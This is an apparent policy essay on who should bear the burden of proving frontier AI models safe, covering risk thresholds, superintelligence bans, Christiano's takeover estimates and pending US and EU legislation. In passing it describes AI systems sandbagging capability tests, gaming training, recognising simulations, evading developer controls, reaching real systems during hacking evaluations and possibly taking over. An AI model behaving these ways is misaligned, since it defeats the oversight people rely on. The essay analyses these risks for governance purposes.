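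Waiting also leaves the option of releasing the model later, while a catastrophe is irreversible. But the rule is hard to apply to human extinction. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the threshold is one in a million, and no existing method could show that a general-purpose frontier model meets it. The rule would then forbid almost everything, and the result would depend entirely on how someone had valued the loss.

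Delay can also lead to deaths, for example if a model would have helped to find a treatment sooner. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

The rule also adds up benefits and losses regardless of who receives them. If a developer would receive 20% of the benefit but bear only 1% of the loss, its own threshold is 20 times as high as society's. If society should accept at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the developer would gain by accepting up to 2%. Making developers liable for harm would narrow this gap, though no company can pay more than it owns.

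Competition makes the calculation harder still. If five developers each take a separate 1% risk of catastrophe, each decision looks acceptable under a 2% threshold, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%. Each developer may argue that its own release adds little risk because a rival will release a similar model anyway. But if the models are close substitutes, the public gets little more benefit from five of them than from one. The combined risk is then too high, and no single developer can fix this by applying the rule more carefully.

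### Barring the most dangerous systems

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform people at almost every mental task. The proposed prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing them. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

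The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, goes further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

The case for a ban on superintelligence is that society may get only one attempt at building it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligent system that escaped human control might leave nobody able to learn anything. A ban would still allow most of what people use AI for, and a temporary one would only postpone the benefits of superintelligence. Advocates can also accept every doubt about verification, and argue that nobody should build a superintelligent system if nobody can show it would be safe.

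The most practical difficulty is defining the forbidden system, since a law has to describe it before it exists. *Reason* magazine objected in November 2026 that the Sanders and Casar bill, which also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, would criminalise some of today's AI. A narrower definition might miss a dangerous system, particularly if the system deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities.

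Other countries would also have to take part, or a rival could build the system anyway. If the ban were temporary, someone would have to specify what evidence would end it. Requiring mechanistic verification could make the ban last for decades, while accepting a record of good behaviour in tests could end it too early. An explicitly permanent ban avoids that choice but removes one reason to look for better evidence.

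### Preparing for existing methods to fail

Christiano thinks existing methods for alignment and control will probably keep working until AI is broadly superhuman, but does not think anyone should rely on this. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance that they break down before then at 20% to 30%. By "break down", Christiano means that people could no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Christiano does not expect today's systems to take over, and thinks developers could push existing methods much further than they have.

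This figure differs from the chance of a catastrophe. People might find a new approach in time after a breakdown, or an AI might take over because developers badly applied methods that were good enough in principle. Christiano's overall estimate for an AI takeover is similar, though he describes this as partly a coincidence. Even if the loss were only ten times the benefit, a 20% chance of takeover would be twice the threshold. However, this estimate covers the whole path to broadly superhuman AI, so it does not settle whether any particular model is safe to release.

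Christiano worries because most current research could fail for related reasons. Some of it tries to shape what models learn from training, but very capable models might try to game their training however developers set it up. Some of it tries to block malicious behaviour, but this stops working once humans cannot recognise that behaviour even when somebody points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem without providing a way to fix it.

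Slowing down would help, but Christiano expects a delay of months or years, not decades. Even after dramatic evidence of severe risk, delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard, and Christiano thinks it is less likely than not. Immediate threats would also take up most people's attention during the delay, so working on a backup now makes sense. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the loss from takeover is 1,000 times the benefit, even that reduction of 0.4 percentage points is worth four times the entire benefit.

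One commenter on Christiano's post argued that it makes little sense to ask whether existing methods will keep working, because they have not aligned existing models. The commenter also claimed that the recent hacking incidents occurred at roughly similar rates across companies' models, even though the companies had invested very differently in alignment. Christiano's definition answers the first point, since a model can be misaligned without being able to take over. The second point is harder to dismiss, and if it is right, existing methods may be contributing less than their developers believe.

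A backup plan can also become an excuse to continue, so developers need to decide in advance what would make them stop. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei again cites the need for flexibility. A fixed trigger can be too strict or too lax, but a trigger gives the public very little assurance if the company can revise it when it is about to lose ground to a rival.

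### Matching freedom to the evidence

Another approach is to limit what a model may do according to the evidence that it is safe. Ordinary tests may be enough for a model that only summarises documents. If the same model works unattended and helps to train its successor, the worst possible harm is much greater, and its developer should have to provide much better evidence. If the estimated risk is 0.5% to 5%, a regulator could allow a use in the table's top row and forbid one in the bottom row.

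This preserves most of the benefits of AI while people work on verification. It also gives developers a commercial reason to produce better evidence, which would let them sell more capable products. Engineers can enforce some of the limits with verified software around the model, whatever its weights contain. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would go in this direction. Under it, a regulator could require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who quote this provision in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

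Limits on a model's access can fail. During Claude's hacking evaluations, one misconfigured connection let it reach real systems. A model can also do harm through text alone, by persuading somebody to act for it.

The evidence for giving a model more freedom comes mostly from settings where it had less. A model that has never had access to a company's payment system has had no opportunity to misuse it, so its clean record is weak evidence of what it would do with that access. Developers could reduce this problem by first testing each new permission in a realistic simulation, but capable models increasingly recognise simulations. Each extension of freedom may also seem too small to refuse, so a model could end up running most of a company's research after fifty minor extensions that no one treated as major decisions.

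### Relying on institutions and resilience

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If so, society cannot depend on every developer aligning every model, or on keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. They favour a broad range of defences and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by fixing software flaws quickly or keeping hospitals running when their computers fail.

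Such measures work against models from any developer, including one that ignores the law. They also raise the acceptable chance of catastrophe without any progress in verification. If better defences reduced the possible loss from 1,000 times the benefit to 100 times, that chance would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, likewise compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal". Kapoor and colleagues have also found that AI agents are limited in open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results.

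That would give institutions time to adapt, but not necessarily when they most need it. A hospital has to change its procedures before it can benefit from a new AI system, but an attacker can use one against the hospital without its cooperation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. Slow organisations could even make matters worse, because defenders have to persuade thousands of them to install a fix. Resilience also works best against harm that people can recover from, and they could not recover from a successful AI takeover. Kapoor and colleagues do not suggest relying on resilience alone, and think institutions need serious reform.

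### A default that depends on the stakes

A government could combine these approaches, because they suit different systems. If people would notice a failure quickly and could reverse it, the developer could deploy the model unless someone showed a specific danger. If a model would work autonomously with access to critical systems, the developer should have to show that its evidence covers that work. If a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, the default should be to wait, even though this might block many systems that would have been safe.

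Someone still has to sort systems into these groups, and developers will want theirs in the most lenient one. But sorting them requires judging how large the loss could be, which is often easier than estimating the chance that a model is hiding something. Preparing for failure and building resilience are worthwhile under any of these defaults.

### Where current laws and proposals put the burden

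Legislators have put forward a wide range of answers. This is where the main ones stood in early December 2026:

| Instrument | Who has to show what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies promise to hire outside auditors | Signed in September; voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Developers assess and reduce the risks, without needing prior approval | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside verifiers assess developers; the government must act to block a model | Before Congress; revised since July |
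| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft, December 2 |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must convince a court that a model is dangerous | Leaked in October; not introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No evidence would be enough | Introduced in September; not law |

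AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Reuters adds that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could still find serious problems, but the commitments give nobody the legal power to stop a release.

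Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers also define in advance which risks are acceptable and go ahead only if the model meets their criteria. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, but the developer is also the first to judge the evidence. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the act's requirements for these models in August 2026, including by making a company restrict or withdraw a model.

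American states have also favoured duties to publish and report. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. California passed a law of this kind, SB 53, in 2025. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Publishing a framework lets outsiders check whether a company kept its promises, but the promises may be too weak.

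The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks by the time they deploy it. The government would license independent organisations to verify developers' work, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* adds that the government could suspend a model's development or deployment. That version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version does not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

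Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the default by requiring approval before release. In September, Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and warned against letting technology companies regulate themselves, as Congress had done with social media (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The bill would partly formalize existing practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

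The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier than MONITOR, with government evaluators working inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Representative Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would bring a company's own threshold closer to society's.

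### When the government has to prove danger

Anthropic's draft bill is the clearest example of the opposite default. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

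To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

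The weakness of current evidence would therefore favour release. Suppose officials could show a 2% chance that a model would kill a million people. The expected loss would be 20,000 lives, but the developer's lawyers could argue that a 2% chance is not an imminent risk. In reality, officials could seldom show even that much, because they would rely on the same limited tests as everyone else.

The draft does address the real danger that a government could block models for political reasons. Hashim reads it as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch has targeted. Courts are a sensible protection against political blocking, but a court could review a temporary halt shortly after it began instead of approving it first. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's language on overriding state laws, and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

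### Who runs the tests

Putting the burden of proof on developers is useful only if someone competent judges their evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a pre-release testing requirement is only as strong as the agency enforcing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would be that agency, and it would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors.

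The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that private verifiers should be licensed because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competition might produce better tests if someone checks their quality. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Licensing could prevent that if evaluators had to find planted problems to hold a licence.

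Public testers also lack good tests. If a licensing agency's test misses 40% of dangerous models, the agency will approve those models, and its approval may reassure people more than the developer's word would have. The agency should therefore publish its test's detection rate, just as developers should.

New rules also take effect slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so no earlier than mid-2028. By comparison, Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5.2 in seven months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to order emergency halts, but until the other measures began, a model could go ahead unless the government found a reason to stop it.
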